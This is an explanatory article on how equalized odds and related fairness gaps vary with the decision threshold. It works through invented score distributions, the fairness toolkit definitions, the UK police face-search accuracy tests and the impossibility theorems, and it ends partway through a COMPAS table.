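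If the groups also differ in spread, the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate can each have two peaks, and the equalized odds gap can have four. For example, it has four when the negatives in both groups have a mean of 0 and the positives a mean of 6, with a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 2 in group B. The peaks are all about 0.161 and occur at thresholds near −1.36, 1.36, 4.64 and 7.36.

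### Two points on the same ROC curve

Within each group of the shift example, the positives score two standard deviations above the negatives. Both groups therefore have the same ROC curve,

$$\text{TPR} = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}) + 2\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a share $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies below. The area under it is 0.921 for A and for B. An auditor who plotted the two curves would see a single line and might conclude that the model treats the groups alike. It does separate positives from negatives equally well in both groups, but a shared threshold selects a different point on the line for each. At any threshold $t$, group B is at the point where group A would be at $t + 0.5$, so B in effect faces a stricter threshold. At 0.75, for example, A has an FPR of 0.227 and a TPR of 0.894, while B has an FPR of 0.106 and a TPR of 0.773.

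The FPR gap is the horizontal distance between the two points and the TPR gap is the vertical distance. The equalized odds gap is the longer of these distances, and the average odds gap is half their sum.

The shape of the ROC curve explains the two peaks. Its slope at a threshold equals the density of positives there divided by the density of negatives, which for group A is $e^{2t-2}$. At strict thresholds, near the lower left corner, the curve is steep, so the two groups' points differ mostly in true positive rate. At a threshold of 1.75, the gap in true positive rate is about seven times the gap in false positive rate. At lenient thresholds the curve is nearly flat, so the points differ mostly in false positive rate. The two gaps are equal at 0.75, where the line joining the points has a slope of 1.

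A useless classifier can put both groups at the same point anywhere on the ROC diagonal, not only at the two corners where it accepts everyone or no one. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* gives an invented mortgage example in which the classifier accepts 30% of those who repay and 30% of those who don't in each group, so it does no better than accepting 30% of applicants at random.

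### How toolkits combine the two gaps

Software packages combine the TPR and FPR gaps in at least four ways, often under similar names. Fairlearn takes the larger absolute gap by default, and so does the R package yardstick, as the code in its *fair equalized odds* (2026) shows. AIF360 has separate functions for the larger absolute gap, the mean of the absolute gaps and the mean of the signed gaps. MATLAB uses the mean of the absolute gaps, which MathWorks' *Explore Fairness Metrics for Credit Scoring Model* calls the "average absolute odds difference".

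Two other versions differ more. *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification* (2021) adds the absolute gaps without halving them, so its "equalized odds" can reach 2. Fidelity's *About Algorithmic Fairness*, which documents the Python library Jurity, averages signed differences but reverses the order of subtraction for the TPR. The table applies each version to the shift example. Where the sign matters, B is the group that AIF360 calls "unprivileged" and that Jurity calls "group 1".

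| How the gaps are combined | Where | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger absolute gap | Fairlearn (default), yardstick, AIF360 | 0.121 | 0.197 |
| Mean of absolute gaps | MathWorks, AIF360, Fairlearn (option) | 0.121 | 0.113 |
| Sum of absolute gaps | *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification* | 0.242 | 0.225 |
| Mean of signed gaps | AIF360 | −0.121 | −0.113 |
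| Mean of signed gaps, TPR reversed | Fidelity | 0 | 0.085 |

Jurity's formula gives zero at 0.75, although A's negatives are more than twice as likely as B's to get a yes. The signed averages in Jurity and AIF360 fail in opposite circumstances. In AIF360's, the TPR and FPR differences cancel when the model is more accurate for one group, which then has the higher TPR and the lower FPR, as in the four-score example at 0.5, where Jurity's gives 0.3. In Jurity's, the differences cancel when one group has both the higher TPR and the higher FPR. *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification* considers this second pattern more unfair, because the favoured group is more likely to get a yes whether or not the yes is correct.

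The choice between the larger gap and the mean also matters when a team sets a pass mark. The larger gap is always between one and two times the mean. MathWorks' *fairnessThresholder* is a MATLAB function that adjusts decisions until a chosen fairness measure is within bounds. By default, it accepts a mean gap of up to 0.05, or an equal opportunity gap of up to 0.05 in either direction. It has no option for the larger gap. At a threshold of 3, the shift example has a mean gap of 0.046 and passes, but its TPR gap is 0.092, nearly twice the function's limit for equal opportunity. A's positives are 2.4 times as likely as B's to be accepted.

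A Fairlearn maintainer similarly objected to the mean because a very low FPR could offset a very high false negative rate, and generally advised reporting the two rates separately. A plot of both signed gaps against the threshold does this, and readers can calculate any of the combined measures from it.

With more than two groups, results also depend on which groups the software compares. The MathWorks credit example fits a scorecard to 1,200 customers and predicts default, the positive class, for those with an estimated default probability above 0.35.

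| Age group | Customers | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 64 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| 30 to 44 | 506 | 0.692 | 0.505 |
| 45 to 59 | 541 | 0.340 | 0.181 |
| 60 and over | 89 | 0.077 | 0.066 |

MATLAB compares each group with the largest one, customers aged 45 to 59. For the under-30s, it reports a mean gap of 0.515, the average of a TPR gap of 0.410 and an FPR gap of 0.619. For the same model and threshold, Fairlearn's default would compare the highest and lowest rates among all four groups and return 0.734, the difference between the FPRs of the youngest and oldest customers. Both figures depend on a small sample, since the under-30 group has only 40 customers who did not default, 32 of whom the model flagged.

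### Differences and ratios

An auditor can divide the groups' rates instead of subtracting them. The difference cannot exceed the larger rate, so if a strict threshold brings both FPRs below 0.001, the FPR gap is also below 0.001. The ratio can still be large, and in the shift example it grows as the threshold rises.

| Threshold | Equalized odds gap | FPR of A ÷ FPR of B | TPR of A ÷ TPR of B | Equalized odds ratio |
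|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.092 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| −0.25 | 0.197 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.121 | 2.15 | 1.16 | 0.47 |
| 1.75 | 0.197 | 3.28 | 1.49 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.092 | 5.80 | 2.37 | 0.17 |

The last column follows Fairlearn, which divides the lowest group rate by the highest for both the TPR and the FPR and returns the smaller result, so 1 means parity and lower is worse. AIF360 divides the unprivileged group's rate by the privileged group's, so its ratio can be any number from zero up. The example gets steadily less fair by Fairlearn's ratio as the threshold rises, even though thresholds of −1.5 and 3 are equally fair by the difference.

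The ratio of A's FPR to B's does not always grow as the threshold rises. If B's FPR were half of A's at every strict threshold, the ratio would stay at 2. Whether it grows depends on how quickly high scores become rarer in each group, which is hard to estimate because few people have them.

Sampling error is the main weakness of ratios. At a threshold of 3, a test set with 1,000 negatives from each group would contain on average 1.35 false positives from A and 0.23 from B, so the measured ratio could easily be zero, one or infinite. *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, which reports both a ratio and the larger absolute gap at a threshold of 0.5, warns that ratios can be unstable when small groups have few positive outcomes, and so interprets the ratio alongside each subgroup's size and confidence interval. Its "EOR" divides the lowest TPR by the highest and leaves out the FPR,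 so it measures equal opportunity, not equalized odds. Small samples can distort differences too. The 18-case example in Fairlearn's user guide has a difference of 1.0 and a ratio of 0.0, the worst possible values, because the classifier gets the only actual negative in one group right and both actual negatives in another wrong.

Unlike differences, ratios also depend on whether an auditor compares acceptance rates or rejection rates. At a threshold of −0.25, A's positives are 1.03 times as likely as B's to be accepted, but B's positives are 3.28 times as likely as A's to be rejected.

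*Local Law 144* (2023), an analysis of how to measure bias in automated hiring tools, tracks the ratio of groups' selection rates over the whole range of thresholds. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who are selected, regardless of the true outcome. In one simulated case, group a's scores form a single bell curve around 50 and group b's form two, around 20 and 80, each with a standard deviation of 10. Group b makes up most of those rejected at low thresholds and most of those selected at high ones, so the disadvantaged group changes from b to a as the threshold rises.

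Suppose that group a's standard deviation is also 10. At a threshold of 35, the tool selects 93% of group a and 53% of group b. At 65, it selects 7% of group a and 47% of group b. The difference is 40 percentage points at both thresholds, but the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.57 at 35 and 0.14 at 65. Measured by the ratio, the bias against group a looks much worse than the bias against group b. This may explain why two summary metrics in the paper, AucDI and PfDI, detect bias mostly against group a in a case where the differences are symmetric.

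When a screening tool only narrows a large pool, a small difference between groups' rates can matter less than a large ratio between them, because the people the tool selects receive all of the burden or benefit. Police face search, which uses very strict thresholds, is an example.

### Threshold sweeps on real data

The examples so far use invented distributions. Experiments that vary the threshold on real data partly agree with the theory, though small groups make the gaps hard to measure.

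Wu, Duan and Luo (2026), in *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction for course withdrawal*, studied a model that predicts which students will withdraw from a course at the Open University, a British distance-learning institution. They trained it on 28,234 student records from the first four weeks of each course and tested it on 4,359 records from other courses, in which 26% of students withdrew. The model did not use disability status, which the researchers reserved for the fairness audit. They then applied three rules to the same scores, flagging the 10% of students with the highest scores, everyone with a score of at least 0.5, or the top 20%. Since the 0.5 rule flags about 17% of students, the three rules act as three thresholds, from strict to lenient.

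| Rule | TPR, disabled | TPR, not disabled | TPR gap | FPR, disabled | FPR, not disabled | FPR gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.292 | 0.321 | −0.029 | 0.034 | 0.021 | +0.013 | 0.029 |
| Score of at least 0.5 | 0.504 | 0.468 | +0.036 | 0.086 | 0.063 | +0.023 | 0.036 |
| Top 20% | 0.526 | 0.506 | +0.019 | 0.116 | 0.088 | +0.028 | 0.028 |

The TPR gap changes sign. Under the strictest rule, the model catches a smaller share of disabled than of non-disabled students who go on to withdraw, and under the other two rules it catches a larger share. The FPR gap grows as the rule loosens and exceeds the TPR gap only under the most lenient rule, as expected if it peaks at lower thresholds. The 95% confidence intervals for all six gaps include zero, and the interval for the TPR gap at a threshold of 0.5 runs from −0.050 to +0.136. Wu and colleagues therefore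 treat the differences in error rates as uncertain. They are more confident that the model flags disabled students more often, by 7.6 percentage points at 0.5.

None of the three rules uses a threshold near the one where an FPR gap would be expected to peak. In the shift example, that peak occurs when about half of all negatives get a positive decision, while the most lenient rule in this study flags about one in ten. Few organisations would run a system that wrongly flags half of all negatives, so the peak at low thresholds often lies outside the range anyone would use. It matters more where false positives do little harm, such as in a first medical screening that leads only to another test.

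Other studies report both gaps at a single threshold. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) measured an ordinary model on COMPAS data and found a TPR gap of 0.26 and an FPR gap of 0.19. On ACSIncome, a set of US census records for predicting income, the gaps were 0.14 and 0.08. The TPR gap was larger on both datasets, so the equalized odds gap at that threshold equals the equal opportunity gap. One of the paper's repairs cut the COMPAS gaps to 0.10 and 0.11 but lowered accuracy from 0.68 to 0.65. After the repair, the FPR gap was slightly larger than the TPR gap, although its margin of ±0.09 is far too wide to be sure of the order.

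Threshold sweeps can mislead if the model changes along with the threshold. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* retrained its fairness method, SAFER, five times at each threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 on three datasets: COMPAS, a German credit dataset, and Adult, which contains census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. It compared each version with an ordinary model at the same threshold, using its own disparity measure. SAFER was at least as fair as the ordinary model at every threshold on Adult, fairer from 0.2 to 0.9 on COMPAS, and almost no different on the German data. These results are evidence that SAFER's benefit does not depend on using a threshold of 0.5, but they don't show how any single model's gap changes with the threshold, because each threshold has its own model.

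In the same experiment, at thresholds below 0.3 on COMPAS, the classifiers gave nearly everyone the same decision and had an accuracy of 0.500, with a disparity close to zero. One of the thresholds where SAFER did better, 0.2, is in that region, so the improvement there has little practical value. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* computes its fairness measures by race at every threshold from 0 to 1, keeps the thresholds where a measure is below 0.01, and then picks the one with the best predictive performance, adding up the scores for each racial group with equal weight. Without that last step, a search for the smallest difference between groups could end at a threshold that flags everyone or no one.

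## A measured case: police face search at five thresholds

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a still from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the government's *Summary*, using software from the company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software for the Home Office, the interior ministry, which published the results in December 2025. The results include error rates by ethnicity, sex and age at five thresholds. As the threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the equalized odds gap between Black and White subjects falls from 39.4 percentage points to 0.6 and then rises to 4.4.

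### How the laboratory ran the test

The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. Of these, 168 were White, 111 Black and 98 Asian. Some photographs followed the police standard for custody pictures. Others were selfies or snapshots taken indoors and outdoors with a phone or camera. The search database held about 180,000 real custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police, about 30,000 for each sex in each of the three ethnic groups. It also held one custody-style photograph of each volunteer.

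The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was in the database, which are the actual positives, and 3,914 searches with the person's photograph removed, which are the actual negatives. A positive counts towards the TPR only if the right person is among the software's top two candidates and scores above the threshold. A negative becomes a false positive if any face scores above the threshold, so its score is its similarity to the closest of about 180,000 wrong faces.

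Each case here is one search, and each volunteer supplied about ten negative cases. A search belongs to the group of the person in the search photograph.

### The gap between Black and White subjects

The gaps below are calculated from the laboratory's rates, as Black minus White. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Threshold | TPR, White | TPR, Black | FPR, White | FPR, Black | TPR gap | FPR gap | Equalized odds gap |
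|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 11.6 | 51.0 | +0.1 | +39.4 | 39.4 |
| 0.75 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 2.4 | 23.7 | +0.4 | +21.3 | 21.3 |
| 0.80 | 98.7 | 99.2 | 0.04 | 5.5 | +0.5 | +5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.85 | 96.9 | 96.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 | −0.1 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.90 | 91.3 | 86.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −4.4 | 0.0 | 4.4 |

At the four lower thresholds, the FPR gap is never smaller than the TPR gap, and it shrinks quickly. At 0.9, no negative search returns anyone, but the system misses more true matches, at a higher rate among Black subjects. The equalized odds gap therefore falls and then rises. So does the average odds gap, which is 19.8, 10.9, 3.0, 0.35 and 2.2 points at the five thresholds, from lowest to highest. In the shift example, the average odds gap had two peaks only when positives scored more than about two standard deviations above negatives. If the face-match scores followed normal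 curves, the overall rates at 0.8 (a TPR of 99.0% and an FPR of 2.7%) would put positives more than four standard deviations above negatives.

The five thresholds show only part of how the equalized odds gap changes. With no threshold, every search returns someone, so the FPR is 100% in every group and the FPR gap is zero. The right person is also among the top two candidates in all but one of the 3,513 positive searches, so the TPR gap is close to zero as well. The equalized odds gap must therefore rise from about zero to at least 39.4 points by a threshold of 0.7. The FPRs at 0.7 and 0.75 fit two normal curves with nearly the same spread and means about 1.2 standard deviations apart. On that rough model, the gap would peak at about 45 points, near a threshold of 0.66. A threshold above every score would return nobody, so the gap would be zero again.

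Between thresholds of 0.7 and 0.85, the TPR gap never exceeded half a percentage point, so an auditor who checked only equal opportunity would have found almost nothing wrong. But at 0.7, searches for Black people who were not in the database returned someone half the time, compared with about one time in nine for White people.

The second rise is less certain than the first fall. The laboratory found that all the ethnic differences in TPR at the 0.9 threshold were statistically significant, but the one between White and Black subjects only narrowly so (p = 0.033), and it did not correct for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction for three pairs of groups would require a p-value below 0.017. The difference between Asian and White subjects (97.9% against 91.3%) would still be significant, but the one between White and Black subjects would not.

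### A shrinking difference and a growing ratio

Between thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8, the FPR gap shrinks to about a seventh, while the Black FPR rises from 4.4 times the White FPR to 9.9 times and then to about 138 times. Someone defending the software could cite the gap to say that a stricter threshold nearly removes the bias, and a critic could cite the ratio to say that it makes the bias thirty times worse.

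The last ratio is much less precise than it looks. The White FPR at 0.8 is 0.04%, and its standard error is also 0.04 percentage points, as it would be if a single volunteer accounted for every false positive in the group. A second such volunteer would have roughly halved the ratio. Black and Asian subjects still clearly have a higher FPR than White subjects at this threshold, since the laboratory found p < 0.001.

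The average for Black subjects also combines two very different rates. At a threshold of 0.8, searches for Black women returned a wrong person 9.9% of the time, and searches for Black men 0.4% of the time. The rate was 0.1% for White women and zero for White men.

| Threshold | FPR, Black women | FPR, Black men | FPR, White women | FPR, White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71.6 | 26.8 | 14.9 | 8.4 |
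| 0.75 | 38.5 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.80 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At a threshold of 0.9, Black men have the lowest TPR of the six combinations of ethnicity and sex, at 83.0%. The TPR for Black women is 90.1%, but the difference just misses statistical significance (p = 0.051). At 0.8, the FPR also differs by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

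These subgroups are small. The 9.9% figure comes from 60 women, and its standard error is 2.6 points, about twice what it would be if their searches were independent. A woman who closely resembles someone in the database can produce false positives with several of her photographs, so more photographs of the same people add less information than photographs of more people.

### Who appears on the list

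A false positive in face search harms the people whose custody photographs come up. A missed match does little harm to the person searched for, as the laboratory points out, although it may well matter to a victim of the crime. The FPR gap is therefore the part of equalized odds that matters most for the people being compared. It is only an indirect measure of this harm, because it sorts searches by the group of the person searched for, and some of the wrong candidates belong to a different group, though most do not.

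The laboratory also counted the candidates directly, using searches for people who were not in the database. It weighted these searches to match the ethnicity and sex of people arrested between 2020 and 2022, and recorded who ranked first. The next table converts the laboratory's percentages into numbers per 1,000 searches.

| Group | Searches for this group | Top candidates, no threshold | Top candidates, threshold 0.7 |
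|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 7 | 40 | 5 |
| Asian men | 72 | 190 | 35 |
| Black women | 10 | 40 | 12 |
| Black men | 86 | 100 | 21 |
| White women | 133 | 160 | 18 |
| White men | 692 | 470 | 38 |

A threshold of 0.7 reduces the number of wrong candidates in every group. It removes 92% of the wrong candidates who are White men but only about 70% of those who are Black women, so Black women's share of the wrong candidates rises from 4% to 9%. A Black woman with a custody photograph is still less likely to be wrongly listed with the threshold than without it. Each group's share also depends heavily on whom the police search for. When the laboratory ran equal numbers of searches for all six groups, Black women made up 37% of the top candidates at 0.7 and White men 4%.

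False positive rates would be higher in the real system, because a larger database gives each search more chances to hit a lookalike. The Police National Database has about a hundred times as many photographs as the test database, and probably a very different mix. The test had 30,000 photographs each of White men and Black women. If the police database mirrors the arrest figures, it has about 13 million of White men and 190,000 of Black women. That would raise the FPR for White men by a larger proportion than the FPR for Black women. The size of the real gap at any given threshold is therefore unknown, and the test is better evidence of how the gap changes with the threshold than of how large it is.

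### Police chiefs raise the threshold and lower it again

The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, had known about the problem for more than a year when the results came out. Wilding and Boffey drew on council documents for their account in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. In September 2024 police chiefs learned from the laboratory's work that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The council ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

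According to the documents, the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias across protected characteristics" but badly damaged "operational effectiveness". Both statements may be true, but the drop from 56% to 14% of searches returning a match doesn't show how many of the lost matches were correct. If 14% of the people searched for were in the database and the software found all of them at both thresholds, then the old threshold had returned wrong matches in nearly half of the searches for people not in the database, and the change removed only those. If instead 56% were in the database and every match was correct, the change lost three quarters of the correct matches.

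The laboratory's test supports the first reading, at least for good photographs. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.85 lowers the overall TPR from 99.8% to 97.4% and the overall FPR from 32.6% to 0.2%. Police often work with worse pictures, in which a true match may score much lower, so the real loss of genuine matches was probably larger than the test suggests. Nobody has published the share of the lost matches that investigators had gone on to confirm, which would settle the question.

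The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The government's *Summary* reports that, at the police setting, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the test, the TPR was 99.0% at 0.8 and 97.4% at 0.85, so the setting is probably about 0.8 or lower. At those thresholds, the FPR for Black women is 9.9% or more. The same document describes the software as more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances", which understates the problem if those circumstances include the setting police normally use.

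### The equality duty

The choice of threshold is also a legal matter. Under the public sector equality duty, British public authorities must have "due regard" to equality in their work. The duty covers how an authority makes decisions and sets no maximum gap between groups. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty by failing to consider how its use of live facial recognition, which scans passers-by in real time, could discriminate, Computer Weekly reported.

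The police chiefs could argue that they considered the matter, since their documents weigh the reduction in bias against the loss of leads. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and was unlikely to survive legal scrutiny. A force can use the test results to compare how each threshold would affect each group before choosing one, so general assurances are less likely to satisfy the duty.

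Police oversight bodies had little chance to raise the issue. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, about fourteen months after the police chiefs. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing. In a joint statement, the APCC (2025), the national association of the elected commissioners who hold forces to account, complained that police had used the software without adequate safeguards and said the absence of any known harm to individuals was "more by luck than design".

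### The replacement software

The Home Office has since bought different software, from Idemia, for its new national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers and the same numbers of searches. Idemia's scores are on a different scale, from about 1,000 to 19,000, so its thresholds are not comparable with Cognitec's. These are the rates for White and Black subjects, in percentages.

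| Threshold | TPR, White | TPR, Black | FPR, White | FPR, Black | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1860 | 100 | 100 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 4.1 |
| 2010 | 100 | 100 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| 2343 | 100 | 100 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 3052 to 3981 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6040 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 7727 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 8640 | 89.7 | 85.1 | 0 | 0 | 4.6 |

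The gap has two peaks and falls to zero between them. The highest score for any wrong face was 3,051 and the lowest score for any right one was 3,981. For these photographs, the software therefore sorts every search correctly at any threshold between those scores, which satisfies equalized odds for every group.

Idemia's improvement over Cognitec comes mainly from better separating right faces from wrong ones, and less from treating the groups alike. At thresholds where each product finds about 90% of the people in the database, the TPR gap between Black and White subjects is 4.4 points for Cognitec and 4.6 for Idemia. The group with the lowest TPR differs between the products, and for Idemia it is Black women. Idemia's false positive rates do look more even. The FPR gap between Black and White subjects is 0.9 points when Idemia's overall FPR is 2% and 3.1 points when it is 5%, while Cognitec's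 gap is 5.5 points at an overall FPR of 2.7%.

The perfect range may be narrower in practice, or disappear. Most of the test photographs were in focus and showed the whole face. Blurred or badly lit photographs would lower the scores of true matches, and a database a hundred times larger would contain closer lookalikes, which would raise the scores of false matches. The laboratory cautions that scores can change with image quality and that the threshold may need adjusting as a result.

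The laboratory's standard of fairness is also lenient. It counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are absent, not statistically significant or of no consequence to the people affected. Differences are less likely to be significant in a small test, which makes it easier to pass. At a threshold of 2010, Black subjects had almost twice the FPR of White subjects, but the laboratory did not count the ethnic differences as significant (p = 0.088).

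Official descriptions of the new software have become simpler over time. In December 2025 the government's *Summary* said it "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation", which is accurate and makes the result depend on the setting. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November, calls it "highly accurate and without bias". The test supports that claim for a band of thresholds on good photographs. Wilding and Boffey reported that the software was due to enter use in 2026, but the Home Office now expects that forces can adopt it from 2027.

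### Inspectors look at the human check

Throughout this dispute the police and the Home Office have relied on human review of every match as the main safeguard. Neither of the laboratory's tests measured how well that review works. According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers had questioned by mistake.

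At the government's request, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, examined the practice and published its findings on 11 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the main ones, drawing on the Guardian's coverage. Some investigators did not know that a result was only intelligence and required further enquiries before they acted on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Some users had searched with pictures that were blurred or contained several faces, unlike those in the laboratory's tests. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly.

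The inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them (about 216,000) returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software. Police chiefs had recorded 56% before they raised the threshold in 2024 and 14% afterwards. A lower threshold, a larger database or a change in the kind of search could each explain the increase since then. When the threshold lets more candidates through, officers have to catch more errors, and the inspectors found that they did not always check the results.

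A week earlier, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), its response to a public consultation, had promised a new law on the use of facial recognition and similar technologies. It also promised an independent oversight body that could enforce standards and seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a system. Police technology would have to pass rigorous independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, but the plans do not require those tests to use the threshold that officers will use, or require forces to publish it. Idemia's software would pass such a test at a threshold of 3500. If a force then set the threshold to 1860, the software would wrongly return someone in 15.6% of searches for Black women and 7.8% of searches for White men who were not in the database.

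## What a gap at one threshold says about bias

Unlike a face-match score, which measures how alike two pictures are, many scores estimate a probability, such as the chance that a borrower will default or that police will arrest a defendant again. These scores can produce a gap between groups even if every score is accurate, so an auditor can't tell from a gap at one threshold alone whether the model is biased.

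### Accurate scores with unequal error rates

If scores are calibrated within each group, a score of 0.8 means an 80% risk whoever has it. If everyone also faces the same threshold, but the groups' risks are distributed differently, for instance with more high scores in one group, the groups' TPRs and FPRs will usually differ.

The four-score example has this pattern with calibrated scores and equal base rates. For unequal base rates, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, suggest a disease that more women than men carry. The numbers here are invented. People with a family history of the disease have an 80% chance of being carriers, and people without one have a 20% chance, whatever their sex. Of 1,000 women, 500 have a family history, as do 200 of 1,000 men. A model gives people with a family history a score of 0.8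 and everyone else 0.2, and a clinic flags everyone who scores at least 0.5.

| At threshold 0.5 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Carriers missed | 100 | 160 |
| Non-carriers flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Non-carriers not flagged | 400 | 640 |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.06 |

A man and a woman with the same family history get the same score and the same decision, and the score is right for both. The TPR gap is still 0.3, because half of the male carriers have no family history, compared with a fifth of the female carriers.

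The same reasoning works for any calibrated score. Let $g(r)$ be the density of a group's scores at risk $r$. Since a share $r$ of the people with that score are positive,

$$\text{TPR}(t) = \frac{\int_t^1 r\,g(r)\,dr}{\int_0^1 r\,g(r)\,dr}, \qquad \text{FPR}(t) = \frac{\int_t^1 (1-r)\,g(r)\,dr}{\int_0^1 (1-r)\,g(r)\,dr}.$$

The right-hand side contains only the threshold and the group's own distribution. Two groups with different distributions can have equal rates at a particular threshold, but accurate scoring does not guarantee this.

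Economists and statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality. The marginal cases are the people close to the threshold. A lender that approves White applicants with a 20% risk of default and refuses Black applicants with the same risk is discriminating at the margin. The TPR and FPR also count people far from the threshold, whose decisions were never in doubt. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that a group's FPR may be high because the group faces a harsher threshold or because it has a higher base rate, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which. The legal scholar Ian Ayres described the same problem in 2002 for tests of discrimination by human decision-makers.

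Their hypothetical case shows how far the FPR can stray from a group's welfare. Suppose that courts detain 100 of the 500 Black defendants who would not go on to commit a violent crime, an FPR of 20%. Prosecutors then start charging minor drug offences, which brings in 500 more Black defendants, all of them harmless and all released before trial. The FPR falls to 10%. Nobody who was wrongly detained is better off, and 500 more people have criminal charges. (The numbers are added here for illustration.)

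Groups can differ in risk and still have equal error rates. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, compare six ways in which groups can differ. The best possible predictor is guaranteed to have equal error rates across groups in only one of them, label shift, and only if it doesn't know which group a person belongs to. Under label shift, the groups have different base rates, but the positives in each group have the same distribution of features, and so do the negatives.

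For example, suppose a blood test for the same disease comes back positive for 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers in both sexes. Flagging everyone who tests positive then satisfies equalized odds. But carriers make up 50% of the women and only 32% of the men, so 80% of the women who test positive are carriers, compared with 65% of the men. If the model is also given each person's sex, its scores become calibrated. Women score 0.8 if they test positive and 0.2 if they test negative, while men score 0.65 and 0.11. A threshold of 0.7 then flags every woman who tests positive and no men.

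### The impossibility results

The conflict comes from simple arithmetic. Precision is the share of positive decisions that are correct. In a group of $n$ people with base rate $p$, there are $p\,n \cdot \text{TPR}$ true positives and $(1-p)\,n \cdot \text{FPR}$ false positives. If the precision is $v$, the ratio of false to true positives is $(1-v)/v$, and therefore

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot\text{TPR}.$$

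The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova concluded in 2017 that if two groups have the same precision and the same TPR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ. The only exceptions are classifiers that make no false positives or find no true positives. The clinic that relies on family history has a precision of 0.8 for both sexes, so its error rates differ between them. The clinic that flags positive blood tests has equal error rates for both sexes, so its precision differs.

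Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result about scores, with no threshold involved. They asked for three things at once: calibration within each group, the same average score for the positives of both groups, and the same average score for the negatives. Call these two averages $m_1$ and $m_0$. A calibrated score has a group average equal to the group's base rate, so for each group

$$p = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0 = m_0 + p\,(m_1 - m_0).$$

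If two groups with different values of $p$ both satisfy this equation, then $m_0$ must be 0 and $m_1$ must be 1. Every positive then scores 1 and every negative scores 0, so the model predicts perfectly.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) derives this result from a more general one about three properties: the score has the same distribution in both groups; it has the same distribution in both groups among cases with the same outcome; and a given score means the same risk in both groups. When base rates differ, no score that is useful but imperfect can have more than one of these properties. The second property is equalized odds at every threshold. If such a score is calibrated, it must therefore have a gap at some threshold, but not necessarily at the one in use.

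### COMPAS at ProPublica's cut-off and at others

These theorems were a response to an argument about COMPAS, an American risk score that rates defendants from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrests. It set its own cutoff, counting a score of 5 or more as "high risk". The table gives the resulting rates as percentages, with precision calculated from the identity above.

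| COMPAS score of 5 or more | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 44.9 | 23.5 |
| TPR | 72.0 | 52.3 |
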